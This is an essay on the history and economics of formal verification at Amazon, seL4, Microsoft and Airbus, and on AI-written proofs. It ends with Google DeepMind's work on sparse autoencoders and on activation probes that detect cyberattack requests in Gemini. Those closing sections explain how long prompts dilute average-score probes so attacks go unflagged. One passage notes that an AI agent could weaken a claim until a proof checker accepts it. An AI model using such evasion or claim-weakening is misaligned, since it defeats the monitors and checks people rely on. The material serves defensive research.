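Newcombe and colleagues also chose their words carefully. They called their internal talk "Debugging Designs", described TLA+ as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code", and at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof". A team working on S3 had been thinking of writing its own program to search through a complicated network design, and it asked for help immediately after the talk. The engineer Fan Zhang specified the design in a couple of weeks, and TLC found two bugs. S3's managers then recommended TLA+ to other teams, and Zhang taught those teams while still new to it.

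Another engineer, Bogdan Munteanu, specified a design with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. Learning TLA+ and writing the specification took two weeks, and TLC found the bug in seconds. Munteanu then added the fix the team had already designed and reviewed, and TLC showed that the bug could still occur in another way.

By the time of the article, seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and managers were setting aside time for it in annual plans. Teams also kept using their specifications after finding the first bugs. When Rath wanted DynamoDB to move data between data centres, the existing specification needed only an addition, and TLC caught a subtle bug in the first version of the new feature.

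The individual bugs are strong evidence, because the engineers can say exactly what would have gone wrong. The claim that all seven teams found TLA+ valuable is weaker, because it comes from the people who introduced TLA+, and they don't mention anyone who tried it and gave up.

The Amazon team openly acknowledges the limits of TLA+. Engineers usually asked how they could know that the code matched the checked design, and the team's answer was "we do not know". TLA+ also couldn't predict a kind of failure that involves no logical error. In this kind of failure, a brief slowdown makes customers' programs repeat their requests, and the extra requests slow the servers further until the service becomes unusable.

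### Easier tools alongside TLA+

According to the 2015 article, engineers at every level had learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks, some of them on evenings and weekends. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that as AWS extended formal methods beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to learn TLA+ and become productive with it. Brooker co-wrote both articles, so the later criticism also comes from someone involved in the earlier work. The two accounts are compatible if the early users were unusual. They had volunteered, and many had a serious design problem to solve.

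Brooker and Desai think TLA+ was hard because it looks more like mathematics than programming. AWS has therefore been developing the P language since 2019. In P, engineers describe a design as components that change state and send each other messages, which is how most of them already think about their services. The S3 team used P for a difficult change to S3's index. Before the change, a program that saved a file and immediately read it back could receive the old version. Modelling the new design in P exposed several bugs early in development.

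Amazon engineers kept using TLA+ for some work after adopting P. They modelled a central part of the Aurora database in both languages and found a way to complete a transaction with 1.5 network round trips instead of two. In AWS slides, Schwiderski-Grosche and a colleague (2023) describe more than ten years of using TLA+ on dozens of projects.

In 2023 AWS also built PObserve, which checks the logs of a running service against its P specification. This partly answers the question engineers kept asking in 2015, which was whether the code matches the design. However, PObserve can only check events that have occurred.

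Other additions were easier to use but did not provide proof. In property-based testing, an engineer writes a rule such as "reading a record returns the last value saved", and a computer tests the code against it with many random sequences of operations. The team behind ShardStore, a part of S3, used this method throughout development. Other teams run a whole distributed system in a simulator that controls the order of every message and failure, so they can repeat a rare sequence exactly.

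AWS proved properties of code only where doing so seemed worth a large investment, mainly at security boundaries. For Cedar, a language for writing access rules, the engineers proved security properties of one version of the program. They then ran that version and the faster production version on the same inputs and compared the results. They also proved properties of Firecracker, which isolates customers' virtual machines from the computers that run them.

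Some of this work made services faster as well as safer. A team rewrote the code for RSA, a widely used encryption method, to handle up to 94% more operations per second on one of Amazon's processors, and proved that the new version was still correct. Such speedups may have helped formal methods survive at Amazon, because managers can see that a service is faster but not which failures a proof prevented.

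### Twenty person-years for one kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it leaves as much of an operating system's work as possible to ordinary programs and keeps only the essentials. What remains has complete control of the machine, so a single fault can expose everything else. It is also short enough to prove. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale*, a 2025 article, gives the size as 8,700 lines of C code, with 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and about two lines of code per working day. The rate isn't quite fair to the seL4 team, which spent much of that time building tools and methods that later projects could reuse. For CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proof at eight times the length of the program.

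The seL4 team completed its main proof in 2009. It shows that the kernel's C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. The specification describes how the kernel must respond to each request from a program, such as a request to send a message to another program. The proof also rules out crashes and many common security faults, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

The guarantee depended on the team's assumptions that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that the hardware worked as described, and that the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler for some versions of the kernel. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that seL4 and CompCert both had bugs despite their proofs. A proven system can still have bugs in parts that the proof leaves out or in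 things that its developers assumed were correct.

The seL4 team could often repair the proof quickly after a small, local change to the code. But one new feature that changed less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to prove, because it violated properties of the kernel that many other parts of the proof relied on. Few companies could have accepted a method in which a week of programming might require a year of proof work.

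Proof suited seL4 unusually well because the kernel is small, changes slowly, and does a job that can be defined precisely. Most products lack at least one of these qualities. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three more reasons why so few other products have been formally verified. Proof needs a mathematical definition of the programming language, which older languages such as COBOL may not have. It is costly even where the tools exist. And the people running existing software may not switch to the verified version. Aviation is a partial exception because its regulators accept formal methods as evidence that software is safe.

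### Training, tools or demand?

People in the field usually blame poor training. Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, asked 170 leading figures what was keeping industry from using the methods more widely, and 130 replied. Each could choose up to 12 answers, including these:

| What limits wider use | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
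| Academic tools have limitations and no professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| The methods don't fit properly into industrial design work | 66.9% |
| The methods are hard to learn | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Managers don't know about the methods | 57.7% |
| Many companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% |
| The methods cost too much, with no perceived immediate benefit | 26.9% |
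| Other approaches to quality work better | 13.1% |

Experts cited lack of training most often, but the survey is a poor test of whether it matters most. The percentages show how many experts mentioned each problem, not how serious they thought it was. Lack of demand is also split across several answers, including reluctant developers, unaware managers and companies that don't care enough about quality. The respondents had spent their careers developing formal methods, so they were more likely to think that engineers needed teaching than that the methods weren't worth learning.

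Their views on profit help explain weak demand. Most (58.5%) thought formal methods were profitable in the medium and long term, and only 15.4% thought they were immediately. One respondent complained that nobody could clearly quantify the benefits. The managers who gave up on CASE tools too early would probably have abandoned formal methods too.

*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020) surveyed 216 professionals in Europe and North America. Respondents generally found formal methods useful and intended to use them more, but considered them hard to use. The main obstacles were the difficulty of applying them to large systems and a lack of skills and education. These answers seem to be evidence against lack of demand as a barrier to adoption. However, people who answer a long questionnaire about formal methods are probably already interested in them,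 and those who intend to use them more may not do so. Garavel and colleagues cite a survey of 31 people in aerospace, in which the top three barriers were education, tools and the industrial environment.

Amazon's history distinguishes between these explanations better than the surveys do. Newcombe failed to interest colleagues in TLA+ before the DynamoDB project and succeeded afterward. The tool was the same and nobody had trained the engineers in the meantime, but they now had evidence that it found bugs they cared about. Whether engineers started using TLA+ therefore seems to have depended on demand. Difficulty mattered later, when AWS tried to spread the method to people with less urgent problems and had to build something easier. One company's experience can't settle the question, but this order fits both surveys. Most of their respondents already knew about formal methods, so they would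 notice the difficulty more than the lack of demand.

Interest in formal methods has grown since. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) reports a sharp increase in web searches for the topic over two years and attributes it mainly to AI. Engineers don't fully understand the programs that AI writes, so they need another way to check them. AI also reduces the work of checking. Because both changes happened at once, we can't tell from the increased interest whether companies had been held back by a lack of need or by the effort required.

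### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem announced that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such work used to be impractical for most projects because it took years of expert effort.

All the libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz and so had fuzzing harnesses, which the researchers automatically turned into specifications. Each specification requires the program made from the harness and the library to finish normally on every input up to 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that this rules out crashes, memory errors and failures of assertions, the checks that programmers put in their own code. The proofs cover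 239 harnesses and apply within a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), published on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the proofs come to about 180 million lines. At the seL4 team's average of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, they would have taken 18,000 person-years. The comparison is crude, since AI-written proofs may be much longer than necessary, but no plausible correction would make the work feasible for a human team.

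Faults that make a program crash must be fixed before anyone can prove that it never crashes. During the work, Claude found and repaired hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in libexpat, a library for reading structured text, let a program write past the end of a block of memory. These repairs are useful even to people who never look at a proof.

The new specifications miss whatever the harnesses they came from missed. A proof based on the few harnesses that GStreamer had in 2024 would cover every input but leave out most of its code. It would also do little to show that the results are right. A photo library that turned every picture black without crashing would satisfy such a specification. For a few programs, the researchers went further, for example by having Claude prove that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

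The proofs cover compiled programs rather than the C code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. But they apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, and most servers and personal computers use x86 or ARM processors, which need differently compiled versions. Work on x86 has begun, and *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. Leip notes that x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V. The team combined leading AI models with expert guidance.

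By the measure of adoption used for the older tools, the 123 proofs are a very large trial. Routine use would require a new proof whenever a library changed, which matters because most of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz finds come from recent changes. An AI model might produce these proofs with little enough effort to remove the problem that made seL4 so laborious to change.

### Writing the proof and choosing what to prove

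Proof writing suits AI because a small, reliable program can check every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, since the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. With static analysis and interpretability, by contrast, a person may have to check each result.

AI models quickly got better at writing formal proofs. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert found that an early version of Anthropic's coding agent could complete many difficult steps but still needed a human "project manager". In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reported that Claude had written a complete, computer-checked proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days and largely on its own.

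Some technical work remains. *RAIN*, an October 2026 paper describing an AI agent that specialises in proofs for large software projects, reports that connecting an ordinary coding agent to a proof checker wasn't enough. Systems that work one small step at a time can also make early choices that lead nowhere in a long proof. But the people who build such agents have to solve these problems, and an engineer who wants a proof no longer needs to spend years learning to write one.

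The engineer still has to decide what the proof should establish. Suppose someone asks for a proof that a sorting program always returns its items in order. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require that the output cont
ains exactly the same items as the input. This omission is easy to spot in a sorting program, but spotting a similar one in the rules for a bank or a hospital might take someone who knows both the business and the notation.

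Some requirements have no mathematical form. Keles contrasts databases, which have a precise definition of correct behaviour, with user interfaces, which depend on taste. To prove that a model never deceives its users, an AI developer would first have to define deception in terms of the numbers inside the model, and nobody knows how to do that.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer asked a model to describe one of the company's software packages formally. A couple of short requests led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus agree that this is an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in specifications remaining difficult, but the limit they describe applies to any proof.

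Making proofs easier to produce also weakens an informal safeguard. When a proof took many years, other researchers examined the specification closely and built further work on it, so an empty or trivial claim would have damaged its authors' reputation. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than anyone can examine that closely. Keles therefore wants every claim of formal verification to list exactly which properties the proof covers and what it assumes.

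*Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) shows how people and AI can divide the work of verifying a computer processor. AI agents wrote most of the proof and could freely change its intermediate steps, since a mistake there couldn't alter the final claim. But they needed the researchers' approval to change the hardware design or the specification. Without this rule, an agent that couldn't prove a claim might have weakened it until it could, and the checker would have accepted the result. The researchers also reviewed about 500 lines of definitions by hand after an agent had finished a task.

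Reading 500 lines is far less work than writing 200,000, but the reader must still be able to tell whether the definitions describe the right machine. Brooker and Desai expect AI assistants to help engineers write specifications too. That would make the notation less of an obstacle, but engineers would have to judge specifications they hadn't written. Brooker and Desai say universities rarely teach even basic formal reasoning.

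## Windows drivers and aircraft software: when a certifier asks for the analysis

Amazon's engineers adopted TLA+ because it found bugs they cared about, and nobody outside the company had asked them to. Makers of Windows drivers and aircraft software have to satisfy an outside certifier. Microsoft required driver makers to run specific analysis tools before it would certify a driver. Aviation authorities instead specify what a manufacturer must show about its software, and they accept proofs in place of some tests.

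### Checking a driver against the rules of Windows

A driver is a program that lets Windows operate a device, such as a printer or a network card. Hardware manufacturers write many of them, and a faulty driver can crash the whole computer. Drivers have to follow Windows' rules. For example, a driver must not take a lock it already holds or release one it doesn't hold.

Microsoft Research began a project called SLAM in early 2000 to check such rules automatically, according to Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004), in *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*. SLAM is a model checker like Amazon's TLC, but it works on the driver's code and not on a separate design. The code has far too many possible states to search, so SLAM searches a simplified version. Ball, Levin and Rajamani (2011), in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, give the example of a driver that takes a lock only if a number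 x is above zero, does some work, and then releases the lock only if x is above zero:

1. SLAM reduces the driver to the one fact that the rule mentions, which is whether the driver holds the lock. It ignores x, so each "if" can go either way.
2. It searches every path through the simplified driver and finds one that skips taking the lock but still releases it.
3. It compares that path with the real code. The path needs x to be above zero at the second "if" but not at the first, which is impossible because x hasn't changed.
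4. It adds "x is above zero" to the facts it keeps track of and searches again. This time no path breaks the rule.

The simplified driver can do everything the real one can, so if it never breaks the rule, neither does the real one. If the path in step 3 had been possible, SLAM would have reported it as a bug. Some drivers could keep SLAM repeating these steps forever, so in one large run Microsoft stopped any check that took more than 20 minutes. Over 97% of the checks in that run gave an answer.

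In 2002 Microsoft formed a team in its Windows division to turn SLAM into a product, Static Driver Verifier (SDV). A driver isn't a complete program, so the team had to write simplified versions of the parts of Windows around it. It also had to write the rules, and a senior manager complained that "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." The version released in 2009 had more than 210 rules. Experts in formal verification wrote only 60 of them, and software engineers and interns wrote or revised the rest. This work was easier to justify than a proof about a single kernel, because Microsoft could check the same rule on thousands of drivers.

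For drivers that used an older Windows interface, 90% of SDV's reports were real bugs, compared with 98% for a newer interface. Both rates are better than Coverity's target of 80%. The designers of the newer interface drew on SDV's rules, and when they couldn't express a rule naturally, they tried to change the interface.

While developing Windows 7, Microsoft made SDV a gate for its own drivers and for the sample drivers it gives to other companies. SDV ran after all the other tools and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. Microsoft fixed every bug SDV found in its own drivers.

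### How SDV lost its place in certification

Microsoft also required outside manufacturers to use static analysis. To certify a driver for a server version of Windows, they had to submit results from SDV, from a second Microsoft tool called Code Analysis for Drivers, or from both.

Microsoft has since retired SDV. Its *SDV Deprecation Announcement* explains that the driver kit for Windows 24H2 no longer includes SDV, although manufacturers could still submit SDV results for some older server versions. Microsoft replaced SDV with CodeQL, which lets engineers search a program's code as if it were a database. Microsoft preferred CodeQL because a dedicated team at GitHub maintains it, it works on more kinds of driver project, and driver makers can write their own searches.

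None of these reasons concerns accuracy. Microsoft replaced SDV, despite its low false-alarm rate, with CodeQL, which was easier to maintain and extend. CodeQL couldn't read SDV's rules, and Microsoft had not yet rewritten them when it made the announcement.

The requirement has outlasted SDV. Microsoft's *CodeQL overview* says it now covers personal computers as well as servers, and Microsoft's *CodeQL FAQ* explains that a driver fails certification if any CodeQL search on a "Must-Fix" list finds a defect.

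### Proof in place of tests

Makers of airliner software follow a standard called DO-178. They break down what the software must do into high-level requirements, then into low-level requirements that describe each function in detail. They must show that the finished program meets both. Under DO-178B, the version introduced in 1992, they did this mostly by testing. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects could spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

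Suppose a function limits a pilot's rudder request to 30 degrees in either direction. A tester might check the result for requests of −45, −30, 10 and 31 degrees, while a proof could show that the result is right for every possible request. But DO-178B gave manufacturers no clear way to get credit for the proof, so a manufacturer that proved the function correct might still have had to test it. Some manufacturers complained about this to the standard's publishers, according to the slides for *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011).

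DO-178C replaced the older version in late 2011, and a supplement called DO-333 explains how formal analysis can take the place of some tests. The main difficulty was coverage. Testers have to measure which parts of the code their tests ran, because code that no test reaches may point to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that shouldn't be there. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 substitutes four other checks:

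- Engineers must prove each requirement completely and justify every assumption behind the proof, such as the range of values a sensor can produce.
- They must show that the requirements specify a result for every input. If the rudder requirements left out angles below −30 degrees, this check would reveal the gap.
- They must show that each result depends only on the inputs that the design allows.
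- They must look for code that serves no requirement, including code that can never run. A person normally does this by reading the code.

These checks would catch some of the weak specifications that make a proof worthless, but they can't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of. This is a serious limit because, according to Moy and Ledinot, errors in systems already in service tend to come from the requirements rather than the code.

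Manufacturers also have to show that whatever they proved about the source code holds after compilation, and they still have to run some tests on the real hardware. The standard doesn't allow unsound tools for this work, so an analyser that skips difficult code, as Coverity does, could not replace a test.

### What Airbus and Dassault saved

In 2002, well before DO-178C, Airbus began using proofs instead of unit tests, which check one function at a time, on software for the A380 airliner. It used Caveat, a tool for proving that a C function meets its low-level requirements. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) notes that only the design and unit-checking stages had to change. Airbus had to persuade the authorities to accept the method as an alternative way of complying with DO-178B. It later used the method on the A400M and A350,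 and one of its experts, Hervé Delseny, joined the group that wrote DO-178C.

Moy, Ledinot, Delseny and their coauthors report that the proofs took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because they made maintenance easier. They don't say how much effort Airbus saved, but they do give figures for Dassault, which tried formal analysis on flight-control software for its business jets. Engineers there had spent about a person-month on each release checking by hand that abnormal inputs couldn't break the software's assumptions. Setting up an automatic analysis also took about a person-month, so it saved no time on the first release. After that, the engineers could mostly rerun the analysis themselves, which saved about a person-month per release.

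Airbus later set itself a much larger goal, to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. By 2018 verification took about 70% of its software development costs. In *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues (2018) describe a new process in which engineers write designs and requirements in formal languages, and software generates most of the material for the proofs and tests. They had not reached the 75% target. They were confident of a 50% productivity gain on two projects but had no definite measurements yet.

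Two years into the new process, Airbus slides titled *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2020) reported that about 60 developers were using it, each after 12 days of training. They had proved 98.5% of 3,315 C functions and tested the others. Only 2.3% of the functions needed a person to help finish a proof. Airbus had made the process mandatory for all new avionics software that it develops itself. The slides were written by Airbus employees and give no figure for the savings, but the company would have had little reason to make the process mandatory if it had cost more than testing.

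### Why replacing a test is easier to justify than adding one

Suppose the unit tests for a piece of software take ten weeks and a proof takes eight. If the authorities require the tests anyway, the proof adds eight weeks. It is worth doing only if it finds faults that the tests miss, and nobody can know beforehand whether it will. If the proof replaces the tests, the manufacturer saves two weeks even if the proof finds no faults.

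Substitution therefore removes much of the uncertainty that makes safety tools hard to sell, because a manager can easily compare the cost of a proof with the cost of the test it replaces. Airbus seems to have reasoned this way. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) reports that until then the company had introduced only formal techniques that earned it credit toward certification.

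One company's choices can't show how strong the incentive is in general. The incentive also depends on having an expensive test to replace. SDV was an extra requirement for driver makers, who gained only the certificate from it unless it found bugs they wanted to fix.

### Do mandates produce paperwork?

People who have to run a tool may do only enough to pass. Driver developers' replies to the *SDV Deprecation Announcement* suggest this happened to some extent with SDV. One wrote that SDV had been hard to get working for ages and had found "less and less useful stuff". Another thought Microsoft had neglected its tools for so long that almost nobody would care when they were gone. These are only a few forum comments, but they describe tools whose results Microsoft had required for server certification.

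Makers of a voluntary tool can tell it has stopped being useful when people stop using it, but makers of a required tool need another way to find out. Google's "Not useful" button serves this purpose for Tricorder. Microsoft seems to have had nothing as good for outside drivers. Ball, Levin and Rajamani had no reliable data on the bugs SDV found in those drivers, and when Microsoft announced SDV's retirement, it was still asking developers which rules had helped and which had caused false positives.

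The same could happen to CodeQL. One developer who replied warned that people would rarely run it because it was separate from the normal build. If a manufacturer runs it only before certification, the reports arrive after the code is finished, when Google's engineers were least interested in such reports. Some of the effort also goes into paperwork. In *Lost in CodeQL Land when setting up my VM lab for HLK*, a developer asks whether one version of CodeQL can produce the results for every version of Microsoft's test kit. The May 2026 kit had a fault that produced an error even for manufacturers who had followed the instructions, and Microsoft told them to apply a waiver. Still, to pass, manufacturers must fix every Must-Fix defect, not just submit a report.

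SDV was also compulsory for Microsoft's own Windows 7 drivers, where it led to hundreds of repairs. Microsoft could see each bug and get it fixed, and its own product would suffer if a driver crashed. The SDV team had also improved its rules by discussing the bugs they found with the drivers' owners. Outside manufacturers mainly sent Microsoft their results. This probably explains part of the difference, but the complaints came more than a decade after Windows 7, and SDV may have become worse by then.

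Airbus had a milder form of the problem. Its developers were supposed to write a function's formal requirements before its code, but some wrote the code first. Requirements copied from finished code are easy to prove but may repeat its mistakes, so Airbus planned stricter checks. It had more reason than a driver maker to get the proofs right, because its proofs had replaced tests.

### What has to exist before a mandate

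Microsoft and the aviation authorities could check compliance because people had already agreed on what the software should do. Microsoft designed the interfaces that drivers use, so it could decide what counted as breaking the rules. Aircraft engineers already had to write detailed requirements for every function, whether they planned to test it or prove it correct.

The authorities also needed a reason to trust the tools. Before Airbus could claim credit for Caveat's proofs, it had to qualify the tool by showing that it gave the expected results on a representative set of cases. Qualification applies to particular settings on a particular kind of machine, so changing either can mean repeating the work. Airbus eventually automated the qualification tests.

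Certification authorities also have to judge the evidence. For the first unit proofs, they had to decide whether Airbus's requirements covered everything each function could do. DO-333 made these decisions easier, but NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* explains that manufacturers and certifiers were still expected to need more guidance. In 2012 NASA commissioned worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins.

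For interpretability, qualifying the tool may be the hardest of these steps. To qualify a probe for deception, a certifier would need representative cases in which a model was deceiving someone and others in which it wasn't. Researchers can instruct a model to lie and record its activations, but this doesn't show that the probe would recognise deception the model learned in training.

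## Google DeepMind: one interpretability method set back, another put into production

A probe for harmful requests is easier to check than a probe for deception, because a person can read a request and judge it. Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simple probes at detecting harmful requests. Its interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, but in March 2025 it reported that the probes did better, and it cut back its SAE research. By January 2026, probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks were running in public versions of Gemini, the company's main AI model.

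### How the two methods are built

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a set of activations for each one. An SAE converts each set of activations, a, into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, … fₘ, most of them zero. Each feature has its own fixed pattern of activations, d₁, d₂, … dₘ, and the SAE adds these patterns together to approximate the original:

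â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

During training, a computer adjusts the SAE to make this total as small as possible:

(size of a − â)² + λ × (number of features in use)

A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate copy. The formula doesn't require features to be understandable to people, so researchers can only hope that rarely active ones will be.

A linear probe gives each token j a score sⱼ, the weighted sum of its activations, and the simplest design averages the scores over all n tokens:

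S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The probe raises an alarm if S is above a threshold τ. Researchers choose τ according to how many false alarms they will accept, using a set of labelled examples separate from the one used to fit the weights.

### A test that the team expected SAEs to win

Nobody knows what a model's true features are, so the team had no direct way to tell whether its SAEs were any good. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested them on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, a task that matters to people outside interpretability. They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar data because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples than a dense probe, which uses all the activations.

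They trained the probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get past a model's refusals. Some of the harmless requests contained harmful text but only asked for a simple task, such as counting the words in that text. The test set used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks from the training set, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising the ones it was trained on.

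Smith and colleagues measured how often a probe gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. The dense probe did so more than 99.9% of the time, even on the unfamiliar data. No single SAE feature could properly separate harmful from harmless requests, even in the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, and it also did well on new examples from the same sources, but it did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar data, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

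The original SAEs' training data did not include the model's own chat replies, so the researchers trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. They also trained dense probes on the SAE's approximation of the activations, â, instead of the real ones. The scores hardly changed on familiar data but fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar data, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The approximation apparently lacked some of the information that helped the dense probe generalize to new kinds of request.

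The team decided to lower the priority of SAE research. One disappointing test would not have been enough to justify that decision, but other groups had recently found that SAEs did poorly at similar detection tasks, at removing knowledge from a model and at steering its behaviour. Smith and colleagues thought researchers had invested too much in SAEs, though they did not call them useless.

SAEs had also proved useful during the project. When the researchers looked for the features that best separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, and only the harmless ones contained questions, so a probe trained on this data might have learned to detect punctuation. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, so SAEs helped clean the data on which the dense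 probe then beat them. SAEs may not have been essential for this, since another group had found similar flaws by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

### Was it a fair test of interpretability?

One reader of the results replied that the SAEs were bound to lose to linear probes. A probe starts from people's definition of harmful intent and finds the combination of activations that best matches it. An SAE has no such definition, and its approximation of the activations loses some of their information. The model may also use a concept that is close to harmful intent but not identical. An SAE that found this concept would lose to the probe, even though it had revealed more about how the model works. The reader suggested testing whether SAEs could predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request after reading part of it.

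Smith and colleagues acknowledge several possible reasons for the result, including that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or may be a concept that the SAEs failed to learn. They could not tell which, and they had become less sure that even a perfect SAE should have won. The objection is therefore a good reason not to judge from this test whether SAEs can explain models. But it doesn't strengthen the case for using SAEs as detectors, because a company that wants to stop cyberattacks needs a detector that matches its own definition of a harmful request.

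Another commenter argued that SAEs should help most when researchers can't collect the labelled examples a probe needs. For example, a program might learn to guess people's jobs from their biographies, using data in which all the nurses are women and all the professors are men. Researchers can't tell from this data whether the program has learned about jobs or about gender. With an SAE, they might find the features that concern gender and remove them. The commenter conceded that deleting gendered words also worked well in an experiment of this kind, so the task was easier than it first seemed.

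The team later reached a similar view. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that SAEs are good for coming up with explanations nobody expected, which is also how Anthropic has used them in audits before releasing a model. But Nanda said they perform worse than much simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

### Why probes failed on long texts

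*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes that Google put into use. Harmful questions about cyberattacks are hard to detect because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. For example, a student might ask how attackers exploited a known flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach.

The researchers trained their main probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. A simple average fails on such prompts. Suppose the threshold is zero and a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5. Alone, it averages 5 and sets off the alarm. If someone puts it in a 900,000-token prompt whose other tokens each score −1, the average is

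(100 × 5 + 899,900 × (−1)) / 900,000 ≈ −1

and there is no alarm. In the tests, where the long prompts were mostly computer code, the simple averaging probe missed 99% of long attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%.

Taking the highest score anywhere in the text avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, a 100-token prompt has a 0.01% chance of causing a false alarm, while a 900,000-token prompt has about a 59% chance. One design that used the highest score missed none of the long attacks but wrongly flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

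The design that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and then uses the highest of these averages. A short harmful passage can still set off the alarm, but one odd token is less likely to do so. The table compares it with other probes and with Gemini 2.5 models that were simply asked whether each request was harmful:

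| Detector | Short coding requests wrongly flagged | Long harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks spread over several messages missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long texts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Chosen ten-token design | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
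| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |

Training on long texts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the computing resources because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The ten-token design got most of the benefit when trained only on short examples. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, tried about 2,500 designs and found one that did about as well.

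The last column combines these errors with several others. Wrongly flagging ordinary requests counts ten times as much as missing attacks, because attacks are very rare. It counts 25 times as much as wrongly flagging harmless security questions, because the researchers thought occasional mistakes on those were acceptable. The chosen probe flagged 6.7% of those questions and Flash flagged 14.1%.

By this measure Flash and Pro both did better than every probe, although the paper says at one point that a probe beat all the language models. The ranking depends on how heavily the measure weights missed attacks. In an earlier version, they counted for only a fifth as much, and the chosen probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. A company has to decide how bad a missed attack is before it can say which detector is better. The uncertainties are also wide, so small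 differences between the best methods may not mean much.

None of these methods does much to stop attackers who keep adapting to the defence.

Even without such attackers, false alarms are a problem because harmful requests are rare. At the rates in the table, the probe would wrongly flag 70,000 of 10 million harmless short requests, and Flash would wrongly flag 30,000. Gemini's real traffic may differ from the test data, but the probe needs a second check after it.

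### What a cascade costs

Checking every request with another language model of similar ability could roughly double the cost of running Gemini. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of running a probe at less than one ten-thousandth of a language model's. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that probes for conversations that might lead to serious harm did about as well as medium-sized language models while using roughly a millionth of the computation.

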